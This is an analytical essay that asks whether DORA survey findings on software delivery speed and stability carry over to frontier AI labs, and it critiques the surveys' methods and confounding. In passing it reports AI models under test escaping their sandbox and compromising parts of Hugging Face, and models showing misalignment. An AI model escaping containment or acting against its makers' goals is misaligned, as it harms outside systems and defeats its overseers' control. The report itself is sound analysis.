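# Does software delivery evidence that speed and stability go together transfer to frontier AI?

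## The claim and the steps needed to carry it over to AI labs

Software delivery is the work of getting a change to a program from the developer into live use. Since 2014 a survey programme called DORA (DevOps Research and Assessment, part of Google since 2018) has asked software professionals how fast their teams do this and how often it goes wrong. DevOps is a movement that tries to bring together the people who write software and the people who keep it running. DORA's researchers report that speed and stability go together, even though a team that releases often might be expected to check each change less carefully and so break more. Harvey writes in *DORA’s software delivery performance metrics*, the programme's own guide, that speed and stability "are not tradeoffs", and that the best teams do well on every measure while the worst do badly on all of them.

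Jez Humble, a co-founder of DORA, goes further. On the account that Humble gives in *Continuous Delivery Sounds Great, but Will It Work Here?*, the practices that allow frequent release are themselves what lowers the risk. They include exact records of every version and setting, automatic tests that run all the time, and constant merging of everyone's work, and together they bring faults to light early. Humble says this holds in finance and government too, and that the practices suit any domain where people expect the software to change substantially over its life. Amazon is one of the examples: in 2011 it released a change every 11.6 seconds on average, while subject to American accounting law and the card industry's security rules. Many slower controls, in Humble's view, amount to theatre, a matter of checklists and meetings which prove that somebody followed the process. (Humble does allow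 that traditional risk management can work when people do it well.)

Labs, regulators and critics all have a stake in whether this evidence carries over to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. In August 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, paused some model work on safety grounds, days after its rival Anthropic had argued that its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary, as Axios reported in *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). A lab that accepted that the evidence transfers could keep releasing models and count its speed as a precaution. A regulator who wants a review before each release would have to consider whether the reviews might make things worse. Price, a practitioner, argues in *Safe at Any Speed*, a popular version of the claim, that monthly release windows and multiple sign-offs lead to the large, hard-to-review and hard-to-undo deployments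 they are meant to prevent. A critic of the labs will want to know whether the evidence supports "faster is safer" or the labs are using it as an excuse.

### What DORA measures

A deployment puts a change into production, the live system that users depend on. The change may be a new feature, a bug fix or a single altered setting. DORA now uses five measures, grouped into throughput and instability.

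| Measure | Group | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| Change lead time | Throughput | Time from a developer committing a change to the shared code until the change runs in production |
| Deployment frequency | Throughput | Number of deployments in a period, or the time between them |
| Failed deployment recovery time | Throughput | Time to recover from a deployment that fails and needs immediate intervention |
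| Change failure rate | Instability | Share of deployments that need immediate intervention, usually a rollback (a return to the previous working version) or a quick repair |
| Deployment rework rate | Instability | Share of deployments that nobody planned and that an incident in production made necessary |

The list has changed over the years. *A history of DORA's software delivery metrics* (Harvey, 2026) reports that change failure rate did not correlate well enough with the other measures in the 2014 survey, and DORA left it out of that year's definition of performance. Recovery time used to cover outages from any cause, including data-centre failures, and DORA counted it as a measure of stability. Since 2023 it has covered only failures caused by a change, and DORA now counts it as a measure of throughput. So in older reports, calling fast teams "stable" partly means that they recover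 quickly. DORA added the rework rate in 2024. *How AI Changes DevOps Performance* (2026), a simulation study, explains that this metric captures defects that reach production without causing an immediate failure.

All five measures count or time deployments, and none records how much harm a failure does. A ten-minute login outage and a leak of every customer's records could each count as one failed deployment in the change failure rate.

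"Whether you are building large language models" or banking applications, Harvey writes in DORA's guide, the five metrics can help you "assess the delivery performance of your application". This is a fair claim about measurement, since a team that runs a chatbot can count its deployments and rollbacks as well as a bank can. But good delivery numbers don't show that a model is harmless, and Harvey does not suggest that they do. Readers could easily confuse delivery performance with harmlessness, because Harvey also writes of delivering software "safely", which there means that changes reach users without breaking the service. Harvey cautions that comparing very different applications, such as a mobile app and a mainframe system, can mislead, but that teams in regulated industries should not use their industry as an excuse not to improve.

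### What a frontier lab ships

An AI assistant has several layers. The bottom layer is the model weights, the billions of numbers set during training that encode what the model can do. The lab puts safeguards around them: standing instructions to the model, filters, and other models that check requests and answers. The top layer is ordinary product code, such as the app and the interface for outside developers.

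These layers change at very different speeds. Felipe Tiengo Ferreira and Parker Barnes, who work on safety for Google's Gemini models, gave rough timings in the Google podcast episode *The One with Parker Barnes, Felipe Tiengo Ferreira, and AI*. Correcting a fault with another round of post-training (the later phase of training, which shapes how a model behaves) takes weeks, mostly to design the steps and build the data, and releasing the result takes hours or days more. A newer, narrower kind of retraining takes a couple of hours, plus a couple more to deploy. Engineers can change instructions and filters almost at once. Blocking the exact wording of a jailbreak (a prompt that gets round the safeguards) is fastest, but a user can get past the block by rephrasing the prompt.

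A lab could therefore report a very high deployment frequency just from changes to filters and app code, while releasing only one new model a year. Harvey recommends applying the measures to one application or service at a time and warns against blending them across an organisation. That advice is close to essential for a frontier lab, because a single company-wide figure would hide new model releases, which are the ones most people worry about.

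### Two meanings of speed, two kinds of failure

"Moving fast" can refer to release cadence, which is how often a lab releases changes of any size, or to capability pace, which is how fast the abilities of its best models grow, whether or not they are released. A lab whose safety team adjusts a filter every day has a high release cadence, even if the model gains no new abilities. If a lab trains a far stronger model but doesn't release it, its capability pace jumps without any change in release cadence.

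Current concern about speed is mostly about how fast AI capabilities advance. Axios reported in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, spoke of the need to pace AI "as the models get more capable". The same month, 1,171 employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement warning that capabilities may accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. In it, they asked the US government to support international work on the tools needed to slow automated AI development deliberately, but did not object to frequent software updates.

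People who try to measure the pace of AI capabilities do not count deployments either. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted competing curves to four capability metrics and found strong evidence of acceleration in three. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed using pretraining loss, which reflects how well a raw model compresses text before the training that turns it into an assistant. Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) describes how this would work. Labs would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a set milestone. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* offers three more indicators: how much AI research is done by AI, how well the company oversees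 its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power. None of these is a DORA measure, and capability is harder to count than deployments. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities most relevant to speeding up AI research are also getting harder to measure.

Failures can be divided in a similar way. One kind is the deployment defect, a fault that makes a released system behave differently from how its makers intended. Google's Barnes gives an example in which several people each write part of a model's instructions and together accidentally tell it to do two opposite things. An engineer who can see the full text the model receives has a good chance of finding and removing the contradiction.

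Capability risk is the danger from what a model can do, and it exists even when the release goes to plan. OpenAI slowed the release of its model Astra in August 2026 because, Axios reported, the company could not rule out that the model had reached the "critical" threshold for cybersecurity in its own risk framework. If OpenAI had released Astra that week without an outage or rollback, the launch would have had a change failure rate of zero, but any ability Astra had to harm other people's computers would have been unchanged.

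The two are not always easy to separate. Altman also said that OpenAI's unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment", meaning that they sometimes act against the goals their makers intended. In a released product, that would be a defect whose severity depends on how capable the model is. Some problems also occur before release. Axios reported that in July 2026 OpenAI models under test escaped their sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain them, and compromised parts of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A lab's failure rate would not include such an episode unless the lab counted test runs as deployments.

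### Who makes the argument

Nobody seems to have published the full argument from DORA's figures to the safety of frontier AI, and it is mostly implicit. People in the industry carry over the software habit of releasing early and improving later, or they reason from a different technology.

Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, came close to making this claim about AI in April 2023, in a passage that the developer Simon Willison reproduced on his blog. Brockman wanted AI to have "early and frequent contact with reality", and suggested that a lab could deploy successive checkpoints (versions saved partway through one training run) instead of infrequent major upgrades. This applies the software engineer's case for small changes to model weights. The lab would release smaller upgrades more often, but the capability gained over a year could be the same.

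Karnofsky (2024) comes closest to making the transfer explicitly, in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*. Karnofsky notes that technology companies release quickly and iterate, and asks whether risk management could work the same way. The proposal is for companies to publish rough versions of their safety policies early and revise them often. These policies are "if-then commitments", pledges to apply certain protections if a model shows a certain dangerous ability. This does not imply that more frequent model releases make models safer, and the essay cites no DORA data. Karnofsky also discloses being married to Anthropic's president and having financial exposure to both Anthropic and OpenAI.

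Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, has made a much bolder claim, this one about how fast AI capabilities should advance. In an interview reported in Goldman Sachs' *NVIDIA CEO Huang urges faster AI development to make it safer*, he called for developing AI as fast as possible because "safety requires technology", and used modern cars as a comparison. Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, also used cars in CFR's *What Could Possibly Go Right with Our AI Future?* (2025), where he argued for putting the technology into use, watching what goes wrong, and then adding the seatbelts. But he also said that the industry resisted seatbelts until others insisted, so the analogy supports regulation as much as speed.

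The opponents do not engage with DORA's data either. In *Reconciling Agile Development With AI Safety*, Kelts and Sharma (2023) grant that Agile, the widespread method of building software in short rounds, has regular risk checks and constant outside feedback that suit responsible AI work. But they call it "a recipe for algorithmic disaster" unless it is seriously changed, because it scatters responsibility, neglects documentation and responds to bad test results with quick fixes when a rethink may be needed. *Carefully bootstrapped alignment is organizationally hard*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that "Move fast and break things" may be a reasonable way to run a website, but that an organisation where a single failure could be catastrophic needs the culture of high-reliability work.

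### The four premises

With the missing steps filled in, the argument needs four premises:

1. Fast software teams do fail less than slow ones.
2. Their speed, or the practices behind it, causes the difference.
3. The same causes operate in AI labs.
4. Those causes act on the risk in question.

The argument needs all four premises to be true. If each has an 80% chance of being true given that the earlier ones are, the chance that all four are true is about 41%.

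The "or" in the second premise affects what a lab should do. If the practices produce the benefit, as Humble believes, then a lab that releases more often without the tests and version records gains no safety and may lose some. Harvey likewise warns that ordering every application to deploy several times a day encourages teams to game the deployment count.

The fourth premise depends on which version of the claim is being made. If the claim is about release cadence and deployment defects, the argument stays close to what DORA measured. DORA did not measure the pace of capability progress or the risks from new capabilities, so a claim about those has to rest entirely on the mechanism. Speed may also do harm that the five measures miss. Google's Ferreira worries that safety researchers who once had two years to prepare for future models now have only a few months before the next one arrives.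 A lab could lose that preparation time even while its change failure rate fell.

Each premise gets its own test below, beginning with what the surveys found.

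## What the delivery surveys measured and found

The claim that fast software teams fail less than slow ones comes mainly from a questionnaire. DORA asks people about the main application they work on, sorts their answers into groups and compares the groups. The figures are respondents' own reports, not counts from release logs.

### Whom DORA asks, and what

Most respondents come through an open invitation. According to DORA's *Accelerate State of DevOps* (2024), the researchers advertise the survey through blog posts, emails and social media, and ask people to pass it on. They add respondents from survey panels to reach industries and groups that the open invitation tends to miss. Nearly 3,000 people answered in 2024. Developers made up 29% of them, managers 23% and senior executives 9%. The median respondent had 16 years of working experience and three years on the current team.

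Some earlier samples were larger. More than 9,200 people answered the survey behind the *2014 State of DevOps Report* (2014) from Puppet Labs, a software company that ran the early surveys with the researchers who became DORA. The company conceded that the sample was not truly random, but argued that its size and variety made the results hold for the whole profession. Size and variety don't justify that conclusion, because even a large group of volunteers may differ from the people who didn't volunteer.

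Respondents mostly worked on established, important applications. Nearly 5,000 people contributed to DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025). Their applications had a median age of eight years, and more than half of respondents said losing theirs would affect the organisation "a great deal".

In DORA's *Survey Questions*, respondents report deployment frequency by choosing one of six bands, from less than once in six months to several times a day. They also choose from six bands for lead time and recovery time, from under an hour to over six months. For the change failure rate, they estimate the percentage of changes that "result in degraded service" and then need a remedy such as a rollback or a quick repair. For rework, they give the percentage of deployments in the last six months that were unplanned and made only to fix a bug visible to users.

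Respondents have to judge what counts as degraded service, which might include a slow page as well as an outage. A fault that a test catches before production does not count, because DORA treats catching it as a success for the process.

For working practices, the survey instead asks how strongly people agree with statements about their team. Some of these statements nearly describe the result they are supposed to predict. One of the three statements for continuous delivery (keeping software ready for release at all times) is that the team can deploy "at any time, on demand", and "on demand" is also the top answer for deployment frequency. One of the two statements about working in small batches includes the phrase "frequent production releases". This overlap in wording accounts for part of the link between these practices and speed, but it doesn't affect the link between the practices and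 failures.

### How answers become performance groups

The labels "elite", "high", "medium" and "low" come from cluster analysis. This method groups responses that are similar to each other and different from the rest on the four original measures: deployment frequency, lead time, recovery time and change failure rate. DORA does not fix the boundaries between groups in advance.

Nicole Forsgren, Jez Humble and Gene Kim explain the appeal of this method in *Accelerate*, the 2018 book that brought the early surveys to a wide readership. The technique, they write in a passage quoted in RedMonk's *DORA Report 2024* (2024), "has no understanding of the semantics of responses". It groups teams without assuming that a low failure rate is good, so if fast teams and stable teams end up in the same group, the reason is that their answers were similar. This strengthens the finding. RedMonk, an analyst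 firm that has Google as a client, also points out the drawback that the groups change every year, and in 2022 no elite group appeared. The standard for "elite" therefore differs from year to year.

Deployment frequency, lead time and recovery time are closely correlated, and all three relate to how fast a team can ship a change. Because three of the four inputs measure something like speed, the analysis will probably group teams mostly by speed, and the failure rate will have much less effect on the grouping.

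Factor analysis, a separate technique, tests whether several answers rise and fall together closely enough to be signs of one underlying trait. Psychologists use it to check whether a set of questions measures a trait such as job satisfaction. DORA uses it to check whether its delivery measures reflect a single trait, called performance. The change failure rate has fit poorly with the other measures from the start.

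The researchers also use structural equation models, which draw arrows between traits and estimate how strongly each trait predicts the next. In Puppet Labs' *2015 State of DevOps Report*, the arrows ran from practices such as automated testing to delivery performance, and from there to profit, market share and productivity. Forsgren and Humble published an academic paper in 2015 on the role of continuous delivery in the performance of IT departments and whole organisations. DORA (2022) used a variant called partial least squares path modelling. It said it chose this method partly because the method aims to predict the outcome as well as possible rather than to test how well the model fits the data.

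The approach has since become more careful, and researchers now draw a diagram of what they think causes what, use it to decide which other factors to adjust for, and report a range of plausible values for each effect. DORA calls the results "principled comparisons" because survey data cannot establish causes as an experiment can. If the diagram leaves out an important common cause, the adjustment will not account for it.

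In the 2015, 2023 and 2025 reports, these models estimate how practices affect delivery performance, how delivery performance affects a company, or how AI tools affect both. The main problem for the argument about AI labs is that they do not estimate whether deploying more often lowers the change failure rate. The evidence for that comes from the group comparisons.

### Failure rates from 2013 to 2023

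The surveys began before the name DORA existed. Puppet Labs' *2013 State of DevOps Report* already used the four measures, with wide answer bands for failures, such as "10–30%". It reported that high performers deployed 30 times as often as the others, with half the failures.

The 2014 definition of performance left out the change failure rate because it did not correlate with the other measures. Yet Puppet Labs reported that year that high performers had a 50% lower failure rate than medium and low performers. These findings can both be true because a correlation depends on everyone in the sample, while a comparison of groups can reveal a gap between the best teams and the rest. Puppet Labs also found no practice that correlated strongly with the failure rate, which weakens the claim that the practices prevent failures.

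A year later Puppet Labs announced that it had debunked the myth that teams must choose between speed and reliability. On the same page it noted that its definition of performance still did not include the change failure rate, which left recovery time as the only stability measure. (Harvey's later history lists the failure rate as part of the 2015 model, which does not match the report.) High performers did have the lowest failure rates that year and low performers the highest, and continuous delivery practices now predicted the failure rate. The size of the gap is unclear because the report gives it as "60 times fewer failures" in one place and "60 percent fewer" in another, and the second is only a factor of two and a half. In a TechBeacon article looking back on three years of surveys, the researchers still named only lead time, deployment frequency and recovery time as measures of performance.

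In Puppet and DORA's *2016 State of DevOps Report*, change failure rates did not fall steadily as deployment frequency rose. High performers deployed several times a day and reported a failure rate of 0–15%. Medium performers deployed between weekly and monthly and reported the highest rate, 31–45%. Low performers deployed less than once a month and reported a rate of 16–30%. The report's summary stated that high performers had "three times lower change failure rates" than low performers and did not mention the medium group.

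That "three times" is a rough figure. Respondents chose from ranges, so the researchers divided the midpoint for low performers, 23%, by the midpoint for high performers, 7.5%. They calculated "200 times more deployments" in a similar way, by assuming four deployments a day for high performers and seven a year for low performers. The large multiples in these reports are best read as evidence of a large difference rather than as exact ratios.

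In Puppet and DORA's *2017 State of DevOps Report*, low performers deployed more often and with shorter lead times than the low performers of 2016, but they also recovered more slowly and had higher failure rates. The researchers suspected that pressure to deploy faster had led these teams to neglect quality. This explanation is a guess, since the two surveys did not follow the same teams, but it shows that DORA's own researchers thought speed could do damage when the practices were missing.

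The strongest wording came in the 2019 report, which, as RedMonk quotes it, claimed six years of consistent evidence that "speed and stability are outcomes that enable each other". Those years include 2014, when the failure rate did not correlate with speed, and 2016, when the middle group had the highest failure rate. "Enable" is also a causal claim, which a comparison of groups cannot establish. The 2019 table, which appears in *State Of Dev Ops Report* on the website of the developer Martin Fowler, gives the elite, high and medium groups the same failure band, 0–15%, even though the medium group deployed between weekly and monthly and the elite group several times a day. Failure rates may have differed within that band, but the survey question was too coarse to show it.

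In 2023, DORA replaced the bands with a slider from 0% to 100%. DORA's *Accelerate State of DevOps Report 2023* (2023) explains that the failure rate had always behaved a little differently from the other measures. The researchers suspected that the wide bands were partly to blame, and they report that the finer scale improved the statistics. The failure rate now rose from 5% for elite teams to 10% for high, 15% for medium and 64% for low. These results are the strongest from any single year for the claim that speed and stability go together.

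Even so, how often teams deployed does not explain most of the gap in 2023. The medium and low groups gave the same answers on speed, deploying between weekly and monthly with lead times of a week to a month. But the medium group reported that 15% of its changes failed and that recovery took under a week, while the low group reported that 64% failed and that recovery took over a month.

### The 2024 table

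The neat order lasted one year. These are the groups from DORA's 2024 survey:

| Group | Lead time | Deployment frequency | Change failure rate | Recovery time | Share of respondents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elite | Less than one day | On demand (several times a day) | 5% | Less than one hour | 19% |
| High | One day to one week | Once a day to once a week | 20% | Less than one day | 22% |
| Medium | One week to one month | Once a week to once a month | 10% | Less than one day | 35% |
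| Low | One month to six months | Once a month to once every six months | 40% | One week to one month | 25% |

The top and bottom rows fit the claim that speed and stability go together, but the middle rows contradict it. High performers deployed more often than medium performers, and their deployments failed twice as often. These two groups make up 57% of respondents.

DORA's researchers, not the cluster analysis, decided which of the two groups was better. They write that there "may not be a universal answer" to whether more frequent deployments or fewer failures are preferable, since it depends on the application and its users' expectations. They then "made a decision" to call the faster teams high performers and the slower, more stable teams medium performers. Ranking by failure rate would have reversed the labels. A reader who sees only the labels will conclude that the better teams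 are the faster ones, but for these two groups that is true by definition.

The report also says that throughput and stability are correlated within all four groups. Nathen Harvey of DORA told RedMonk the same, but said the results between groups were unexpected. RedMonk notes a precedent in 2016, so this was at least the second time that the middle groups had ranked out of the expected order.

A team with a lower failure rate can still have more failures if it deploys more often. By DORA's figures, elite teams deployed 182 times as often as low performers and had an eighth of the failure rate, so they had about 23 times as many failed deployments a year. This is a good trade for most web services, because each failure is small and someone reverses it within the hour, but it would be a bad one wherever a single failure can do lasting harm.

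### Why recovery time moved to the speed side

The same report reorganised the measures. DORA writes that by 2024 the change failure rate correlated strongly with the other three, but statistical tests still did not support combining all four into one factor. The researchers had long suspected that the failure rate was a proxy for rework, the extra changes a team must make when a delivery goes wrong. So they added the question about unplanned bug-fix deployments, and found that its answers and the failure rate formed a reliable separate factor. The report grouped recovery time with lead time and deployment frequency.

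The reason is practical as well as statistical. A team usually recovers from a bad deployment by shipping another change, either a repair or a return to the old version, so a team that can get any change into production in twenty minutes can deploy a repair just as quickly. DORA now describes throughput as the speed of making updates of any kind, including those that respond to a failure. It had already moved toward this description in 2023, when it narrowed its recovery question to leave out outages that no deployment can fix.

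Reclassifying recovery time as a measure of throughput weakens the early evidence, because it was the only stability measure in the 2014 and 2015 definitions of performance. Under today's grouping, the finding that speed and stability formed one trait shows only that three measures of throughput correlated with each other. Change failure rate, the only measure from those years that still counts as instability, did not correlate with them in 2014.

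Speed and stability do not always move together. DORA reports that more than half of the teams in the 2024 survey showed differences between their throughput and their stability, which is why it now treats them as two factors.

### The seven profiles of 2025

In 2025 DORA replaced its four performance levels with seven team profiles, as RedMonk's *DORA 2025* (2025) describes. The profiles are based on eight measures: throughput, instability, team performance, product performance, individual effectiveness, time spent on valuable work, friction and burnout. The table shows how DORA describes the delivery side of each profile.

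| Profile | Share | Throughput | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Foundational challenges | 10% | Low | Unstable |
| 2. The legacy bottleneck | 11% | Regular updates | Unstable |
| 3. Constrained by process | 17% | No rating; inefficient processes absorb the effort | Stable |
| 4. High impact, low cadence | 7% | Low | Unstable |
| 5. Stable and methodical | 15% | Low | Stable |
| 6. Pragmatic performers | 20% | Above average | Stable |
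| 7. Harmonious high-achiever | 20% | High | Stable |

DORA takes these profiles as powerful evidence that the trade-off between speed and stability "is a myth". Profiles 6 and 7, which include 40% of respondents, are both fast and stable. This rules out a strict trade-off, in which every gain in speed would reduce stability.

But the profiles also show that teams can be stable without being fast. "Constrained by process" and "Stable and methodical" together make up another 32%, and both have stable systems. DORA describes Stable and methodical teams as slow, yet they score well on product quality and report little burnout or friction. They could serve as a model for careful, deliberate releases. Stability doesn't guarantee that a team is healthy, though. Constrained by process teams are just as stable, but they are burnt out, and DORA says they produce little of value.

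None of the seven profiles is a clear case of fast, unstable teams, although DORA cites one of them, "High impact, low cadence", as proof that "speed without stability is a dangerous and unsustainable proposition". Two pages earlier, DORA describes the same teams as having low throughput and high instability. If so, they are not evidence about speed without stability. If anything, they slightly support DORA's main claim, since being slow has not made them stable. The warning may still be right, because the same survey linked heavier use of AI tools to both higher throughput and higher instability.

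The profiles also show less than the old levels did about whether speed and stability go together. Six of the eight measures concern people, products and working conditions, so a profile may group its members mainly by how content and effective they are, and only a little by delivery speed. DORA's survey data would allow a more direct test, such as comparing the average failure rate at each level of deployment frequency, but the 2025 report does not include that breakdown. It gives the distribution of answers for each measure separately. For example, 16% of respondents deployed on demand, and 18% reported that more than 32% of their changes failed.

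### How far this supports the first premise

The most reliable result is that the group that deployed most often also reported the lowest failure rate, in 2014, 2015, 2016, 2023 and 2024. This held even though the samples, answer scales and number of groups changed over those years, so it is unlikely to be a fluke of one survey. It shows that a team can deploy many times a day and, by its own members' account, rarely break things.

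The surveys also give good reason to doubt that slowness protects a team. The slowest group in 2024 deployed less than once a month and still reported that 40% of its changes failed. A manager who defends a six-monthly release as safer would need other evidence.

In the surveys, the fastest teams report fewer failures than the slowest ones, but failures do not fall with each step up in speed. The middle groups were out of order in 2016 and 2024, shared a band in 2019 and followed the expected order in 2023. The argument's first premise therefore holds only as a comparison between the fastest and slowest teams. This gives some reassurance to an AI lab that already deploys several times a day, but very little to one considering a move from monthly to weekly releases. In 2024, the group that deployed between once a day and once a week reported twice the failure rate of the group that deployed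 between once a week and once a month.

All of these comparisons are between different teams at one moment, so they do not show what happens when a single team speeds up. DORA itself says the most useful comparison is of the same application over time.

DORA rarely finds that industry predicts delivery performance, and it sees high performers in every sector it covers, although retail did better than the others in 2019. This slightly strengthens the case for transfer, because it counts against the claim that a particular business is too unusual for the findings to apply. However, AI products may be an exception on DORA's own theory. In its 2025 report, DORA says that adding AI to a service brings in the difficulties of running machine-learning systems, and it expects these to change both the speed and the stability of delivery.

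## Confounding, survivorship and other ways the correlation could mislead

The surveys compare different teams at one moment, but the argument about AI labs depends on what causes what. Some readers thought the early research had settled that question. One endorsement at the front of *Accelerate* credits the book with "proving not just correlation" but causation.

Forsgren (2016), the book's first author, is more careful in slides for a talk. According to the slides, researchers can go beyond reporting correlations if they follow teams over time, run a randomised experiment, or state in advance a theory of what should affect what. Forsgren notes that the survey data meet neither of the first two conditions, so the causal claims rest on the theory. Stating a theory in advance stops researchers from hunting through the data for chance patterns, but it does not protect against some other factor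 producing the predicted pattern.

DORA's 2024 report makes a similar point, citing John Stuart Mill's three conditions for causation: the two things must vary together, the cause must come first, and the researcher must have accounted for other explanations. The survey can show that two things vary together. Because each person answers only once, the order of events is "theoretical, not part of our data", DORA writes. Whether the survey accounts for other explanations depends on how well its researchers adjust for other factors.

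### What could make a team both fast and stable

A confounder is a third factor that affects both speed and failures, making them move together. DORA gives the example that shark attacks rise when people eat more ice cream, because more people go to the beach and buy ice cream on hot days.

Skill is the obvious candidate for a confounder among software teams. Good engineers make fewer mistakes and need less time to write, test and release a change, so a team of them would be fast and reliable even if speed did not improve reliability. DORA asks respondents about their years of experience, but experience is a crude proxy for ability.

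Money can have the same effect, because a company can spend it on tools that improve both speed and quality. Price describes a project at Shopify, an e-commerce company, where a dedicated team overhauled the system that automatically tests every change. The time within which 95% of test runs finished fell from 45 minutes to 18, and a measure of test reliability rose from 88% to 97%. If Shopify's developers then released faster and broke less, the investment would explain both. Price's main example, the British bank Monzo, is hard to interpret for the same reason. Between mid-2018 and early 2020, its engineers deployed more often per head while incidents fell, but the engineering staff also grew from about 50 to more than 250.

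However, Price reports that companies with more than 5,000 employees did worse than smaller ones in DORA's 2019 survey, so a large budget alone doesn't produce an elite team. But headcount is a poor measure of how much a company spends on each team.

The design of the software also affects both speed and stability. In a loosely coupled system, a team can release its own part without waiting for other teams, and a fault in that part is less likely to bring down the rest. Derek Jones, who writes about software engineering research on the blog The Shape of Code, knows companies that want to deploy about as often as Google but can't get close without restructuring how they build and release software. A manager who ordered a team in DORA's "legacy bottleneck" profile to release every day would be copying an elite team's schedule without changing the design of the software.

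Teams also choose their speed to suit the product. *An Empirical Study of Architecting for Continuous Delivery and Deployment* (2018) surveyed 91 practitioners. Fifty said their applications were ready for release at least once a day, but only 34 said they automatically deployed that often. The study suggests that constraints of the field and concerns about quality may explain the gap.

This last confounder could bias the surveys in either direction. If the teams with the most to lose release slowly and test hard, they will be slow and stable, and including them will hide some of any benefit of speed. If the products that suit rapid release are also the easiest to keep running, the surveys will exaggerate the benefit. Web services probably fit that description, since the company controls every running copy and can reverse a change in minutes, which a maker of software for hospital equipment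 can't do.

DORA reports that industry rarely predicts delivery performance, but industry is a coarse measure of product differences. The same bank runs a marketing website and the ledger of its customers' accounts, and a broken release would do far more harm to the ledger.

DORA says it plans for confounding. Derek DeBellis, its lead researcher, told DX, a newsletter on developer productivity, that the team lists possible confounders, such as the size of the organisation, before writing the survey, because "if we don't have them in our data ...". That is good practice, but the claim that speed and stability go together rests on the group comparisons, which don't adjust for confounders. When the two middle groups came out of order in the 2024 survey, DORA's researchers wrote that this "suggests that factors besides throughput and stability influence cluster performance".

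DORA's own theory is, in one respect, a theory of confounding. If good testing makes a team both fast and reliable, testing is a common cause of the two. This reading fits Harvey's advice in KubeFM's *Why Better Metrics Do Not Guarantee Better Delivery* (2026) that teams should improve their underlying capabilities and conditions instead of chasing the numbers.

### Fast typists and hurried typists

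Confounding can reverse the sign of an effect as well as exaggerate it. The standard example, from the psychologist Ellen Hamaker, is typing. As *Trade-Off vs. Common Factor* retells it, people who type quickly may also type accurately because they are good typists, but each of them makes more errors when typing faster. *Integrating Intra and Interindividual Phenomena in Psychological Theories* notes that forcing people to type faster increases their errors, although comparing fast typists with slow ones would suggest the opposite.

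The comparison between typists helps an employer decide whom to hire, but not whether to tell current staff to hurry. DORA's group comparisons are the same kind of evidence, so they don't help a lab decide whether to speed up its releases.

In the simulated data of *Accounting for Within- AND Between-Subject Effects* (2019), faster typists make fewer errors than slower ones (a slope of −1.6), but each typist makes more errors when typing faster (+1.4). Another simulation, *Typing Speed*, has 50 people with 50 typing sessions each. A single regression through all 2,500 sessions produces a negative slope, even though errors rise with speed within each person. A large sample doesn't prevent this problem. DORA has collected responses from more than 39,000 people since it began, but if its comparison has the problem, another 39,000 such responses would only make the wrong estimate more precise.

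The same can happen with software teams. In this invented case, skill runs from 1 to 10, pace is the number of deployments a month, and two rules hold:

- Failure rate = 0.40 − 0.06 × skill + 0.01 × pace
- Pace = 4 × skill

By the first rule, each extra monthly deployment raises a team's failure rate by one percentage point. The second says that better teams choose to go faster. Three of the teams in a survey would look like this:

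| Skill | Deployments a month | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 38% |
| 5 | 20 | 30% |
| 10 | 40 | 20% |

Across teams, the failure rate falls steadily as pace rises. Suppose the manager of the skill-5 team sees these results and doubles its pace from 20 to 40 deployments a month, expecting the 20% failure rate of the team already deploying at that pace. The skill-5 team's skill hasn't changed, so its failure rate rises to 50%, and its failed deployments go from six a month to 20.

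The example proves nothing about real teams, because its first rule assumes that a faster pace does damage. The table would be the same if skill had no effect and each extra deployment lowered the failure rate by half a point, and in that case the manager's decision would have worked. Nobody could tell the two cases apart from the survey, even with statistical adjustment, because every team with a given skill also has the same pace. Skill and pace are less closely linked in real teams, so a researcher who could measure skill well might find equally good teams that release at different rates, or could watch what happens when one team changes its pace.

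DORA has become careful about this distinction. In 2025, it studied AI coding tools by comparing, as RedMonk quotes it, "two people who share the same traits, environment, and processes", one of whom uses AI more. This is still a comparison between people, and the tools might introduce faults for reasons unrelated to speed. But DORA did try to hold skill and working conditions constant, and it found that more AI use went with both higher throughput and higher instability.

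### Teams with room to improve

Factory managers argued about this long before software teams did. One school held that a plant must choose between quality, cost, flexibility and fast delivery, while another held that it can build up these strengths one on top of another. Schmenner and Swink tried to reconcile the two views in *On theory in operations management* (1998) with their theory of performance frontiers.

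The frontier is the best combination of results that a plant could achieve with its present equipment and methods. A plant well short of it has slack, such as idle machines or duplicated work, and can improve speed and quality together by removing that slack. A plant close to its frontier has little slack left, so it has to give up some quality to gain speed, unless it invests in equipment or methods that move the frontier.

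Software teams fit the theory easily. A team that copies files to its servers by hand can automate the copying and release faster with fewer mistakes. But another team may already have excellent automation, and its remaining delay may be a two-day test that catches real faults. That team can save the two days only by accepting the faults or developing a faster test.

If most teams are well short of their frontiers, a survey will show speed and stability going together, and the trade-off facing the best teams will barely appear in the results. Manufacturing research has had the same problem. Rosenzweig and Easton (2010), in *Tradeoffs in Manufacturing?*, combined two decades of studies and found that manufacturers on average do not report trade-offs among quality, delivery, flexibility and cost. They also warned that most of the studies had surveyed plants at a single point in time, which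 limits the conclusions they support. *Zero-sum and frontier trade-offs* (2011) explains why the usual statistics may miss a trade-off at the frontier. A trade-off that applies to every plant shows up as a negative correlation, but one that begins only after a plant has become good at several things at once may not, so researchers need other methods to look for it.

The evidence for the theory is mixed. *Beyond the trade-off and cumulative capabilities models* examined 1,438 plants and concluded that manufacturers don't use the trade-off model in practice. *A note on ‘beyond the trade-off and cumulative capabilities models’* reanalysed the data and found some plants that did well on many measures, but also much evidence consistent with trade-offs. *Impact pathways* calls the field's theories helpful but says they lack robust confirmation. The frontier idea is also hard to refute, because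 a supporter can explain any plant that escapes a trade-off by saying it must have had slack.

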